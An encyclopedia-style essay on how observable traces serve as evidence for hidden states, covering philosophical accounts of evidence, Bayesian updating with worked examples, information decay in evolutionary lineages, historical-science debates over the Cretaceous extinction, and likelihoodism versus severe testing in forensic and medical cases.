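# Evidence: How Observable Traces Support Claims About Hidden States

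## What evidence is

Evidence is whatever supports a claim or counts against it. Courts, laboratories, hospitals and archives rely on it, and so does anyone who looks out of the window to check whether it rained overnight. People usually cannot observe the thing they want to know about, so they infer it from something they can observe. A detective infers how a murder happened from a bloodstain, and a historian infers what happened at a meeting from its minutes. Philosophers study this kind of inference in epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of science, and statisticians study it using probability theory.

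Four terms are enough to describe how people use traces to infer what they cannot observe. The *hidden state* is the fact, past event or property that they want to know about but cannot observe directly. A *trace* is an observable thing or record that the hidden state may have produced, such as a fossil, a rash or a test score. A *hypothesis* is a claim about the hidden state, such as that it rained in the night, and it normally has rivals, such as that it did not rain. *Background assumptions* are what a reasoner takes for granted about how such traces arise, such as that rain wets pavements or that the laboratory did not mix up its samples.

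### How a trace comes to be evidence

The simplest account of why a trace bears on a hidden state is causal. In Read the Sequences' *What Is Evidence?*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event linked by cause and effect to whatever one wants to know. When someone looks at an untied shoelace, for example, light bounces off the lace into the eye, the eye sends signals to the brain, and the brain builds a picture of an untied lace. Had the lace been tied, the light would have arrived in a different pattern and produced a different picture. A causal link provides evidence only if the effect differs in this way. If a machine beeps for both winning and losing lottery numbers, typing the numbers causes the beep, but the beep doesn't help anyone tell which numbers will win. A rock beside the shoe doesn't show whether the lace is tied either, because the reflected light leaves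 the rock in much the same state in both cases. Photographic film records the difference, so a photograph can serve as a trace later.

Yudkowsky also puts this technically. An event is evidence about a target only if the two have mutual information, which means that learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other. He measures this relative to the reasoner's current uncertainty. That qualification matters because a causal link alone does not determine what a given person can conclude from a trace.

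Longino (1979), in *Evidence and Hypothesis*, imagines two men who walk into a house and see a grey hat on the bannister. One believes that only Jones owns a hat of that shade, and concludes that Jones is in. The other believes that only Smith throws his hat on the bannister in just that way, and concludes that Smith is in. Longino compares their background beliefs to the oxygen around a match, which nobody calls the cause of the flame, although the match would not light without it. She concludes that a person's beliefs about which things go together, rather than any natural relation, causal or otherwise, determine what that person takes a thing to be evidence of.

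This is compatible with the causal account because the two accounts answer different questions, which Thomas Kelly separates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006). Koplik spots reliably indicate measles, and presumably did so long before any doctor noticed. Kelly calls this indicator evidence. Someone who doesn't know of the connection, however, would be unreasonable to conclude from the spots that a patient has measles. She lacks what Kelly calls normative evidence, the kind that makes a belief reasonable. Conversely, if one of the men at the bannister is wrong about hats, the hat does not indicate Smith, even if the man reasons sensibly from what he believes.

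How strongly an observation supports a hypothesis also depends on which rival explanations are available. Many organisms fit their surroundings so well that people took the fit as support for a designer. Darwin's theory then offered a second possible explanation. On a view that Kelly describes, this alone reduced the support for a designer, even though the organisms had not changed and no one yet had reason to prefer Darwin's explanation.

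A trace is evidence when it supports one hypothesis about a hidden state over its rivals, given certain background assumptions. So "the hat is evidence" is incomplete, because it leaves out the hypotheses and the assumptions. With different rivals or assumptions, the same trace may support a different hypothesis, or none.

### Private states, known propositions and public records

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing can be evidence. To a forensic scientist, evidence is a physical object that can be bagged and labelled. Bertrand Russell took it to be sense data, the contents of present experience, and W. V. Quine took it to be the stimulation of the sense organs. Kelly suggests that the accounts differ because people use the concept for several purposes, and perhaps nothing could serve all of them. The two purposes that conflict most are justifying what one person believes and settling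 disputes between people.

The role of evidence in justifying beliefs favours the view that evidence consists of private mental states. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified exactly when it fits the evidence the person has at the time, and that "only mental states can serve as evidence in the relevant sense" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evidentialism and its Discontents*). Michael Huemer takes a similar position in Fake Nous' *Evidence Is Seemings*, where he derives all justification from appearances, the states in which something seems to a person to be so.

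Much of the support for this view comes from a thought experiment in which a demon deceives a woman by giving her exactly the experiences an ordinary observer would have. She seems to see blood on a knife and believes it is there, but there is no knife. Still, she has reasoned as carefully as the ordinary observer, and many philosophers judge the two equally rational. If being rational means responding correctly to one's evidence, the two must have the same evidence, and what they share is how things seem to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* sets out another argument, that justification has to stop somewhere. If each belief needs a further justified belief to support it, the chain never ends. But nobody asks for evidence for a pain in the lower back, and the pain itself seems enough to justify believing that one has it.

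Williamson argues in *E = K, but what about R?* that a person's evidence is everything that person knows. People use evidence to reject hypotheses inconsistent with it, to find the hypothesis that best explains it, and to judge how probable a hypothesis is given it. He argues that all three uses require evidence to be a proposition, something true or false. The proposition that the suspect's blood is on a knife may be inconsistent with a hypothesis, but the knife itself can't be. The proposition must be true, because false evidence would rule out true hypotheses, and the person must have access to it, which Williamson takes to mean knowing it. True evidence can still mislead, as when someone skilfully frames an innocent woman and the real facts about where the fingerprints were make her guilt highly probable.

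The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions one of the premises, since Newton seems to have explained the tides themselves, which are a physical occurrence, rather than a proposition about them. The deceived woman is a more serious problem. She does not know that there is blood on the knife, because there is none. If she never stops to think "it looks as if there is blood", she does not know that either, so she has no evidence for her belief. That seems to make the belief no better than a whim, and Kelly considers this a serious drawback. Williamson concedes that she has no evidence, but replies that her belief comes from a good way of forming beliefs, used in unlucky circumstances, while a whim comes from a bad one. This explains why nobody should criticise her, but it may not capture everything people mean when they call her belief reasonable.

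Private states are poor evidence for settling disputes, because nobody can inspect another person's experience. Robert Boyle, a founder of the Royal Society, insisted that people witness experiments together. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, at first based all empirical knowledge on sense data. Kelly recounts that he gave this up mainly because he became convinced that private experience could not support a shared science. Williamson points out that a Holocaust denier who is consistent and blinkered enough may do very well when judged by how things seem to him, even though most of the relevant evidence consists of historical facts open to anyone. But requiring all evidence to be public goes too far. Someone with a headache has excellent grounds for believing that she has one, and nobody else can have those same grounds.

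For inferences from traces to hidden states, evidence is best understood as something public that different people can examine, though propositions and experiences still have a role. When a laboratory finds a suspect's blood on a knife, the knife is the trace. The proposition that the blood matches is a premise in the reasoning, and the analyst's experience of reading her instrument is part of what entitles her to accept it. A colleague who doubts her can re-examine the knife, which he can't do with her experience.

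### A wet pavement

Once a reasoner has put numbers on her assumptions, she can calculate how much a trace should change her belief. Suppose she sees in the morning that the pavement is wet. The hidden state is whether it rained in the night. Before looking, she gave rain a probability of 0.2. If it rained, the probability of a wet pavement is 0.95, since it might have dried after a light shower. If it did not rain, the probability is 0.1, since a burst pipe or someone washing a car could have wet it.

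The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. These are the *prior odds*, the odds before she takes the trace into account. The *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. Between them stands the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the trace if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Here it is 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. Bayes's theorem, which takes its name from the British cleric Thomas Bayes, connects the three:

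posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This gives odds of 0.25 × 9.5 = 2.375. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the wet pavement raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 2.375/3.375, or about 0.70.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write P(H | E) for the probability of hypothesis H given trace E, and not-H for the rival. Then

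P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds form. Orloff and Bloom (2022) point out in *Bayesian Updating* that P(E) cancels, so the reasoner doesn't need to know how often pavements are wet in general. Counting gives the same answer. In a thousand such nights, it rains on 200, and 190 of those leave the pavement wet. Of the 800 dry nights, 80 also leave it wet. Rain therefore accounts for 190 of the 270 wet mornings, or about 0.70.

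A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 favours its rival. At exactly 1, the trace is no evidence either way, as with the lottery machine that always beeps.

People can also agree more easily on the likelihood ratio than on any other part of the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) notes that people with different opinions about a hypothesis can often accept the same figure for how strongly it predicts the data. A neighbour who thought rain as likely as not would apply the same 9.5 and get a probability of about 0.90. In a desert town where it rains on one night in a hundred, the same ratio would give rain a probability of only about 0.09. This limits how well evidence can settle disputes, because people who read a trace with the same assumptions change their odds by the same factor but reach the same conclusion only if they started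 with the same odds.

Many philosophers use this arithmetic to define evidence. E is evidence for H if H is more probable given E than without it. Peter Achinstein, whose objection Kelly reports, thinks this definition counts too much as evidence. The news that the Olympic champion Mark Spitz has gone swimming makes it more probable that he has drowned, yet it hardly seems to be evidence that he has. A defender of the definition can answer that the news is evidence, but doesn't seem to be because the probability that he has drowned is tiny both before and after we hear it.

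### The street-cleaning lorry

The woman at the window now learns that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by, spraying water. The pavement would be wet whether or not it had rained, so both likelihoods become 1. Her earlier figure of 0.1 for wet pavement without rain covered all rainless nights, most of which had no passing lorry, and she now knows that a lorry did pass. The likelihood ratio drops from 9.5 to 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds of 0.25, which puts the probability of rain back at 0.2. It does not fall lower because the lorry is equally likely to pass after a rainy night or a dry one. If the city sent lorries out only after dry nights, the lorry would itself be a trace of a dry night.

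Support of this sort is *defeasible*, meaning that further information can weaken or remove it. That information may break the link to the conclusion, as the lorry does, or favour the opposite conclusion. Her first answer of 0.70 was correct for what she knew then. Kelly calls it controversial whether any evidence is safe from defeat, and he stresses that what a person may reasonably believe depends on her total evidence.

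Two pieces of evidence can each strongly support a hypothesis and together refute it. In an example from Williamson, someone picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and a perfectly reliable device reports that it is either 50 or an odd number below 50. Since 25 of those 26 numbers are odd, the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. A second report, that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, would also give 25/26 if taken alone. Together the two reports leave only 50, which is even. Williamson uses the example to show that the metaphor of weighing evidence can badly mislead, because it suggests that each item keeps the same weight regardless of the other evidence.

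The woman's discovery about the lorry concerned the *provenance* of the water. Provenance is the history of a trace: what produced it, who handled, altered or selected it, and how anyone knows this. A defence lawyer also questions provenance when he suggests that a corrupt officer planted the bloody knife. He can accept the laboratory's findings about the knife and the blood while offering a different history of both, in which the knife would have turned up whether or not his client was guilty.

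## How a hidden state leaves a trace

A trace connects a hidden state to an observer through a chain of physical events. The state has to cause an effect, the effect has to last, and someone has to find it. Dinosaurs left footprints when they crossed mudflats, and the tides washed most of them away. The sun baked a few hard, and the sediment that covered them slowly turned to rock. Millions of years later, erosion exposes some of these prints and then destroys them unless someone finds them in time.

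How much we can learn about the past from its traces depends on whether different pasts would have led to the same present. Laplace imagined an intellect that could work out the whole past from knowing every force and the position of every object. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, point out that this takes more than determinism. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started, even if its motion is fully deterministic. A process that involves chance can still leave good evidence of the past if it seldom changes what it passes on.

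### How information decays over time

Sober and Steel measure what the present reveals about the past by mutual information, the quantity that Yudkowsky used to define evidence. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values. p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, while p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each value alone. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Otherwise the sum is positive. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally probable answers.

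Suppose the animals in some lineage have either striped or plain coats, and at each step (a thousand generations, say) the coat switches with probability 0.02. Let s be the probability that the coat is the same as it was at the start. After one more step, this probability becomes 0.98s + 0.02(1 − s) = 0.02 + 0.96s, so the amount by which it exceeds one half shrinks by 4 per cent at each step. Since s starts at 1, it equals (1 + 0.96^n)/2 after n steps.

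A biologist now sees a striped animal and asks whether its ancestor n steps ago was striped or plain. The likelihood ratio in favour of striped is

(1 + 0.96^n) / (1 − 0.96^n)

| Steps | Probability that the coat is the same | Likelihood ratio | Mutual information in bits, if both ancestral coats were equally probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 5.0 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.012 |
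| 100 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.0002 |

Sober and Steel follow the statistician Richard Royall, who suggested a ratio of 8 as the boundary between strong and weak evidence. The ratio for the striped coat falls below 8 at the seventh step.

The Markov chain convergence theorem shows that this kind of decay is very general. It applies to any system with a finite number of states that meets four conditions:

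- The probabilities of moving from one state to another stay constant. Footprints that turn to stone break this condition, because wet mud loses its shape in hours and rock takes millions of years.
- The system can get from any state to any other, though perhaps only through several intermediate states. Mathematicians call this irreducibility. A system that can get permanently stuck in more than one state may hold information about its past forever.
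- The system is aperiodic, which roughly means that it isn't locked into a fixed cycle. If the coat changed at every step without fail, the biologist could count the steps and recover the original coat exactly.
- The current state fixes the probabilities of what happens next, and the earlier history makes no further difference. This is the Markov property.

When all four conditions hold, the mutual information between past and present approaches zero exponentially fast as the time between them approaches infinity. But the events people study are only finitely remote, since life on Earth is about 3.8 billion years old. The theorem also leaves open whether the information might temporarily rise before approaching zero.

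The data processing inequality closes that gap. It applies to a chain in which a distant cause D produces a nearer cause P, which produces an effect E. It assumes only that P *screens off* D from E, meaning that once someone knows P, learning D gives no further information about E. Then I(E;D) can't be greater than either I(E;P) or I(P;D), even if the two links are different kinds of process. Suppose one scribe copies a manuscript, a second scribe copies the copy, and the original is then lost. However careful the second scribe was, his version can't hold more information about the original than the first copy does. But if he also consulted the original, the first copy no longer screens off the original from his version, which may then hold more information about the original than the first copy does.

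Both results are mathematical truths and apply to gases and manuscripts as much as to animals. Whether a particular fossil or document satisfies their assumptions is an empirical question.

### Several descendants of one ancestor

A lineage loses information over time, but it can also split, and each branch then keeps its own trace of the ancestor. Suppose that three lineages separated at the ancestor, changed independently, and all have striped coats ten steps later. The three coats are *conditionally independent*, which means that once the biologist knows the ancestor's coat, seeing one descendant's coat doesn't help her predict the others. She can therefore multiply the three likelihood ratios. Each is about 5, and their product is about 120, which is stronger evidence than the ratio of 49 from a single descendant after one step. If one of the three coats were plain, it would cancel one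 of the striped ones and bring the ratio back to 5. After fifty steps, it would take fifteen descendants, all striped, to reach 49, and lineages that had been separate for so long would rarely all agree.

Biologists sometimes know more about an ancient ancestor than about a recent one. Sober and Steel imagine an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants, only two of which come from a particular later ancestor. The example is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the later ancestor doesn't screen off the earlier one from the other ninety-eight descendants.

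Descendants that share part of their line of descent from an ancestor usually provide less information about the ancestor's state, because a single change on the shared part affects several of them at once. For a trait with two states and equal rates of change in both directions, separate lines always provide at least as much information as shared ones. But Sober and Steel report that shared lines can provide more when the trait has five or more states, for certain rates of change and enough descendants.

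### Traits that spread against selection

The kind of process at work also affects how much information survives. Sober and Steel study this with the Moran model, a standard model in population genetics. The population has a fixed size, and at each moment one individual produces a copy of itself and one individual dies. Suppose that all 100 animals in a population now have some trait, and we want to know whether 50 or only 5 had it in the distant past.

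If the trait makes no difference to survival or reproduction, and there are no mutations, the probability that it eventually spreads from i animals to the whole population of N is i/N. With selection, the probability is (1 − c^i)/(1 − c^N), where c is below 1 if selection favours the trait and above 1 if it works against it.

| Selection | Probability of spreading to all from 50 animals | Probability of spreading to all from 5 animals | Likelihood ratio |
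|---|---|---|---|
| For the trait (c = 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Against the trait (c = 1.1) | 0.0084 | 0.000044 | about 190 |

Selection in favour of a trait works like the bowl with the marble. It takes the population to the same end from many starting points, so the end reveals little about the start. A trait that selection opposes almost never spreads to the whole population, but when it does, it very probably started out common. This comparison assumes that the biologist already knows which process was at work. It is not evidence that a trait spread against selection, which the table shows to be very unlikely.

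Darwin used the same reasoning about common ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins help any animal that swims, so the resemblance is weak evidence that both inherited fins from a shared ancestor. Similarities that are useless or harmful are much better evidence. Sober and Steel warn that selection does not always hide the past. If selection favours whichever trait is in the majority, the present can be better evidence about the past than it would be without selection, at least when the smaller of the two starting numbers is below half the population. They also show that their ordering of the processes still holds over long finite times with low mutation rates.

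### Why the past leaves so many traces

The calculations so far have followed one feature of a system, but most events have many effects. The philosopher Carol Cleland bases her optimism about historical science on this fact. She was responding to Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who had written that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them.

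*Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (Cleland, 2001) starts from what the philosopher David Lewis called the *asymmetry of overdetermination*. A local event usually leaves far more effects than anyone needs to infer that it happened, but it rarely determines by itself what will happen next. A volcanic eruption throws out ash, pumice and gas, and a geologist can infer the eruption from a small part of the debris. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because it depends on many conditions and geologists don't know them all. In Cleland's other example, the perfect crime, a murderer has to remove the footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust separately, although one decision not to fire the gun would have prevented them all.

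Lewis held that small collections of traces are enough to fix their causes. Cleland allows that traces may only make their causes highly probable, which is enough for her argument. In *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (2013), she gives the asymmetry a physical basis. Volcanoes never draw their debris back in, in keeping with the second law of thermodynamics, and waves spread outward from their sources rather than converging on them. Since one event usually has many effects, an otherwise improbable collection of traces probably has a common cause. Cleland concludes that historical scientists do well to propose several rival causes and then look for a *smoking gun*, a trace that one of them explains better than the others.

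Her main case is the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, about 66 million years ago, which killed the large dinosaurs. Before 1980, the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes, a nearby supernova and a meteorite. Luis and Walter Alvarez were trying to find out how long a thin layer of sediment from that time had taken to form when they found unusually high levels of iridium in it. At some North American sites, levels were a thousand times the normal background. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core while the planet was forming, but many meteorites are rich in it. Volcanoes can also bring it up from below, so the iridium favoured both a meteorite and volcanoes over disease, but didn't show which of the two was responsible. Geologists then found quartz with a cross-hatched pattern of fractures in the same layer. They knew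 of such quartz only from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, and the discovery convinced most of them that there had been an impact.

It was still unclear whether the impact had caused the extinction. Peter Ward, a palaeontologist, looked for ammonites (extinct shelled relatives of squid) in Spanish cliffs and found none in the ten metres below the layer, which suggested that they had died out long before the impact. Further up the coast, in France, he found plenty within a metre of the layer. The French find was much stronger evidence than the Spanish gap, because ammonites would be very unlikely to appear just below the layer if they had died out tens of thousands of years earlier. A gap in one place can easily arise because the animals lived elsewhere or left no fossils there.

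### When the surviving traces do not decide

The philosopher Derek Turner doubts that the asymmetry justifies as much optimism as Cleland thinks. In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), he argues that even if the present contains enough information to determine what happened in the past, the evidence scientists have may not be enough to decide between rival hypotheses. In a burnt-out house, for example, charred beams, ash and melted glass each prove that there was a fire, so an investigator could lose most of them and still be certain of it. But if a faulty wire and a dropped cigarette would have left the same remains, finding more ash won't help her tell which one started the fire.

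Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, accepts that much research fits Cleland's description but gives two further reasons for caution. Geological processes often degrade or destroy the traces that a hypothesis predicts, so failing to find them is only weak evidence against it. Historical scientists also can't intervene in what they study, so they have to work with whatever traces survived. A physicist, by contrast, can build an accelerator to make an unseen particle do something that distinguishes two theories.

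Turner once gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something palaeontologists would never discover. In 2010 two teams reconstructed the colour patterns of small feathered dinosaurs from grains of the pigment melanin in exceptionally well-preserved Chinese fossils. The grains had survived all along, but people had to learn how to infer colour from them. The case shows how risky it is to declare a question permanently closed. Cleland uses it to distinguish information that scientists can't yet reach from information that no longer exists. That distinction is correct, because by the data processing inequality no instrument can recover from a fossil what the fossil no longer contains. But it doesn't establish how many unanswered questions involve each kind of information, and scientists often can't tell which kind a question involves until someone finds a way to answer it.

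### How past events bear on one another

Currie argues in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* that this debate focuses too much on the link between a past event and its present traces. Past events also depended on one another, so evidence about one can support a claim about another. For example, according to the snowball earth hypothesis, the planet froze over at least twice around 590 million years ago. Some 50 million years later, a great variety of animals appeared in the Cambrian explosion. Their ancestors must have lived through the freeze, which is a reason to think that it left some open water, even if no rock from the time settles the matter.

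Currie's longer example concerns sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs. Their bones indicate that they grew from about 5 kilograms to some ten thousand times that weight in around twenty years, which seems too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But a warm-blooded giant would have needed an enormous amount of food. An African elephant weighing 5 tons spends sixteen hours a day browsing, and the largest sauropods weighed about ten times as much. Sauropods seem to have managed by swallowing plants without chewing them and by using their necks to reach food without moving their bodies. If they were warm-blooded, they must have fed in some such way, so evidence that they could makes it more plausible that they were warm-blooded.

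This partly answers Turner, because traces of one event may settle a question that another event's own traces leave open. It works only if at least one of the two claims has separate evidence, and Currie thinks both do in the sauropod case. If warm blood and the feeding were each the only reason to believe in the other, they would fit together, but there would be no evidence for either. Support also tends to weaken as it passes from one claim to the next. If bone bears on feeding only through what it reveals about metabolism, then by the data processing inequality it can't carry more information about feeding than about metabolism.

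### Learning how traces form

In the coat example, the rate of change was assumed to be 0.02, but a biologist would have to measure it. Currie points out that for bones and rocks, the background assumptions come from scientific theories, such as those about how fossils form. Scientists can't rerun the Cretaceous, so they study present-day processes similar to the one that makes a trace, then apply what they learn to the single event they are investigating.

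Experiments provide some of this knowledge. Turner describes a study in which researchers made living birds run through mud to learn how the distance between footprints depends on speed. Another team fermented living relatives of Jurassic plants and measured their nutritional value to estimate how much nourishment sauropods could get from their food. That estimate holds only if the modern plants are similar enough to the ancient ones. An experiment can also show what a process would produce even if that process never happened in the past. In the 1950s, Stanley Miller and Harold Urey passed electrical discharges through methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water, and produced amino acids, which are building blocks of life. Cleland notes that most scientists now think the early atmosphere did not contain much methane or ammonia. The experiment does not show that life began in such a mixture.

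Other knowledge comes from cases where people already know what happened. After Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980, botanists saw ferns quickly take over the devastated ground. This helped palaeontologists interpret the abundant fern spores just above the iridium layer, where the pollen of flowering plants suddenly disappears. In Connecticut, geologists wanted to know whether the magma that formed a long ridge of basalt had risen straight up or flowed sideways. They took sideways flow seriously because observations of volcanoes in Iceland had shown that it can build similar formations. The arrangement of crystals in the rock then supported a version of sideways flow in which magma spread outwards from a series of rising plumes.

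A likelihood ratio compares how probable a trace is under two explanations, and scientists need observations to estimate both probabilities. Rock from craters and nuclear test sites showed that a violent shock fractures quartz in the cross-hatched pattern. To use the quartz as evidence for a meteorite rather than volcanoes, geologists also had to examine rock from large eruptions. If they had found the same fractures there in similar quantities, the likelihood ratio would have been close to 1.

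## How a trace favours one hypothesis over another

Geologists decided between a meteorite and volcanoes by asking which of the two made fractured quartz more probable. The philosopher Ian Hacking turned this kind of comparison into a general rule in 1965, the *Law of Likelihood*. A trace E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 if and only if

P(E | H1) > P(E | H2)

*Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) separates this weak form of the law from a strong form, on which the likelihood ratio also measures how strongly E favours H1. Royall defended the strong form and used an urn example to explain what different ratios mean. Suppose one urn holds only white balls and another holds equal numbers of white and black. Someone draws from one of them, putting the ball back each time, and gets three white balls in a row. This result is certain with the first urn and has a probability of 1/8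 with the second, so the ratio is 8. Five white balls would give a ratio of 32, which Royall took as even stronger evidence.

*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) calls these cut-offs quite arbitrary. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that Hacking himself came to doubt whether a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application.

Under the law of likelihood, a trace supports a hypothesis only relative to a named rival. The wet pavement favoured rain over no rain by a factor of 9.5. But a burst water main outside the house would certainly have wet the pavement, so the likelihood ratio of rain to a burst main is 0.95, which very slightly favours the burst main. Rain may still be far more probable, because water mains seldom burst.

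The choice of rival hypothesis can change the value of a DNA match. *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008) discusses a murder in New Zealand in which a witness saw a man of Maori appearance run from the scene. Police found blood there that was not the victim's, and later arrested a Maori man. If the defence accepts that the suspect was the man who ran but denies that he was the killer, nothing is known about the killer's ancestry, and the scientist should ask how common the DNA profile is in New Zealand as a whole. If the defence argues that the witness identified the wrong man, the killer was probably still Maori, and the scientist should ask how common the profile is among Maori. These frequencies differ, so the likelihood ratio depends on which argument the defence makes.

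### A positive test for a rare disease

A hypothesis can remain improbable despite a high likelihood ratio, as rain did in the desert town despite the wet pavement. Suppose that a test detects a disease in 95% of the people who have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.95/0.05 = 19, well above Royall's benchmark of 8. If 1% of the people tested have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 19 to 99, which is a probability of about 16%. Out of 10,000 people, 95 of the 100 with the disease test positive, but so do 495 of the 9,900 without it, so about five out of six positive results are false alarms.

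People often confuse the probability of a trace given innocence with the probability of innocence given the trace. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. Aitken and Taroni explain it with an example from the statistician John Darroch. One of the 20,000 men in a town has committed a rape, and a trace at the scene shows that he is a miner. The town has 200 miners, and all of them have the same trace on their clothes or in their homes. Of the 19,999 innocent men, 199 have the trace, or about 1 in 100. But a man who has the trace has only a 1 in 200 chance of being guilty, if nothing else is known about him.

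### Four accounts of the same result

Philosophers disagree about whether the positive test is good evidence of disease. Bayesians count it as evidence because it raises the probability of disease from 1% to 16%, but they have several ways of measuring how strong that evidence is. *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) lists three: the posterior probability minus the prior (0.15 here), the posterior divided by the prior (about 16), and the likelihood ratio (19). For a disease that half the people tested have, a positive result would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.95. The difference would be larger (0.45) and the quotient smaller (1.9), but the likelihood ratio would still be 19. Two Bayesians who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which disease the test supports more strongly, because they use different measures.

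Choosing the prior is a more serious problem. The 1% comes from counting patients, but nobody has a comparable count for a single past event. In the English rape case *R v Adams*, which Aitken and Taroni describe, the defence tried to get the jury to combine all the evidence using Bayes's theorem. The worked calculation started with odds of 200,000 to 1 against guilt and a probability of 1 in 20 million that an innocent man's DNA would match. The victim had failed to pick out Adams at an identity parade, which divided the odds on guilt by 9, and an alibi halved them. If these items are conditionally independent, the odds on guilt come to about 5.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.85. Starting with odds of 2 million to 1 against guilt would give a probability of only 0.36. The Court of Appeal rejected the method as likely to confuse jurors.

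Bayesians reply that jurors who never mention a prior still have to judge how plausible guilt was without the DNA. They add that disagreements caused by different priors shrink as evidence accumulates. After three positive tests with independent errors, someone who started at 1% would be at 98.6%, and someone who started at 50% would be above 99.9%. This second point works well for doctors, who can often test again, but it helps less when only a few traces of an event survive.

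Likelihoodists avoid the problem by claiming only that the positive result favours disease over health by a factor of 19. Royall distinguished how to interpret a result as evidence from what to believe and what to do, and applied the law of likelihood only to the first. Elliott Sober accepts a prior when it rests on known frequencies, as the 1% does, and otherwise reports only the likelihood ratio. Likelihoodism therefore gives people no advice on what to believe in many of the cases where they most want it. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* raises this concern with the example of a 99% reliable tuberculosis test.

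Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks likelihoodists go wrong even about evidence. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) she takes up an old objection about playing cards. The top card of a shuffled deck turns out to be the ace of diamonds. An ordinary deck gives that card a probability of 1/52, while a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds makes it certain, so the card favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have equally favoured a trick deck made up entirely of that card, so a likelihoodist can always claim strong evidence against an ordinary deck.

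Royall answered that this confuses evidence with belief, since a person can accept the ratio of 52 and still consider a trick deck very improbable. A mathematical reply is that if she names the ace-of-diamonds deck before drawing, she will get misleading evidence from an ordinary deck only once in 52 draws on average. In general, if H0 is true, the probability of getting a ratio of k or more in favour of a particular rival H1 is at most 1/k. This is because P(E | H0) is at most P(E | H1)/k for every outcome with such a ratio, and the values of P(E | H1) can't add up to more than 1. The bound no longer holds if she chooses the rival to fit the card she drew. The Law of Likelihood gives the same ratio either way, so likelihoodists need something besides the law to explain why choosing the rival afterwards is worse.

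Mayo makes that difference central to her account, which she calls severe testing. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) she contrasts the Law of Likelihood with error statistics, which judges a method by how often it would lead to mistakes. On her view, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Someone who picks a trick-deck hypothesis to match the card has run a test that the hypothesis could not fail. The disease test is much better, because a healthy person would have had a 95% chance of testing negative.

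That verdict is awkward for Mayo, since most people who test positive are healthy. She replies that the 16% is the frequency of disease among people with positive results, and doesn't measure how well anyone has tested the claim that this patient is ill. She gives the example of a student who gets a high mark in a demanding exam but comes from a town where few students are ready for college. She argues that it would be unfair to treat his mark as weaker evidence of readiness than the same mark from a student elsewhere. The example shows why people sometimes want to keep base rates out of an assessment, but not that a patient should ignore them when deciding whether to have an operation.

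Others accept whichever hypothesis would best explain the trace, provided that the explanation is good enough. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*, and Cleland's smoking guns work this way. Disease explains a positive result better than health does, because sick people usually test positive and healthy people rarely do. Anyone who diagnosed the disease for that reason alone would be wrong five times out of six. Peter Lipton, who defended this kind of inference, treated it as a complement to Bayesian reasoning. He held that people judge how probable a hypothesis is partly by how well it would explain things, and that they also take into account their background knowledge, which here includes how rare the disease is.

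Bas van Fraassen raised the more general difficulty that the true explanation may not be among those anyone has thought of, in which case the best of them is only "the best of a bad lot". Defenders of inference to the best explanation answer that background knowledge often gives good reason to think that the true explanation is among the candidates. It does for the patient, who either has the disease or doesn't, but it didn't for naturalists before Darwin, who had no way of knowing that their list of explanations left out natural selection.

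The Bayesian answer of 16% is the most useful of the four for the patient, because she wants to know the probability that she is ill and the prior comes from a reliable count.

### From the fibre to the crime

Anyone calculating a ratio must first decide which hypotheses to compare. Forensic scientists sort these hypotheses into a *hierarchy of propositions*. Source propositions concern where a trace came from, activity propositions concern what somebody did, and offence propositions concern whether it was a crime.

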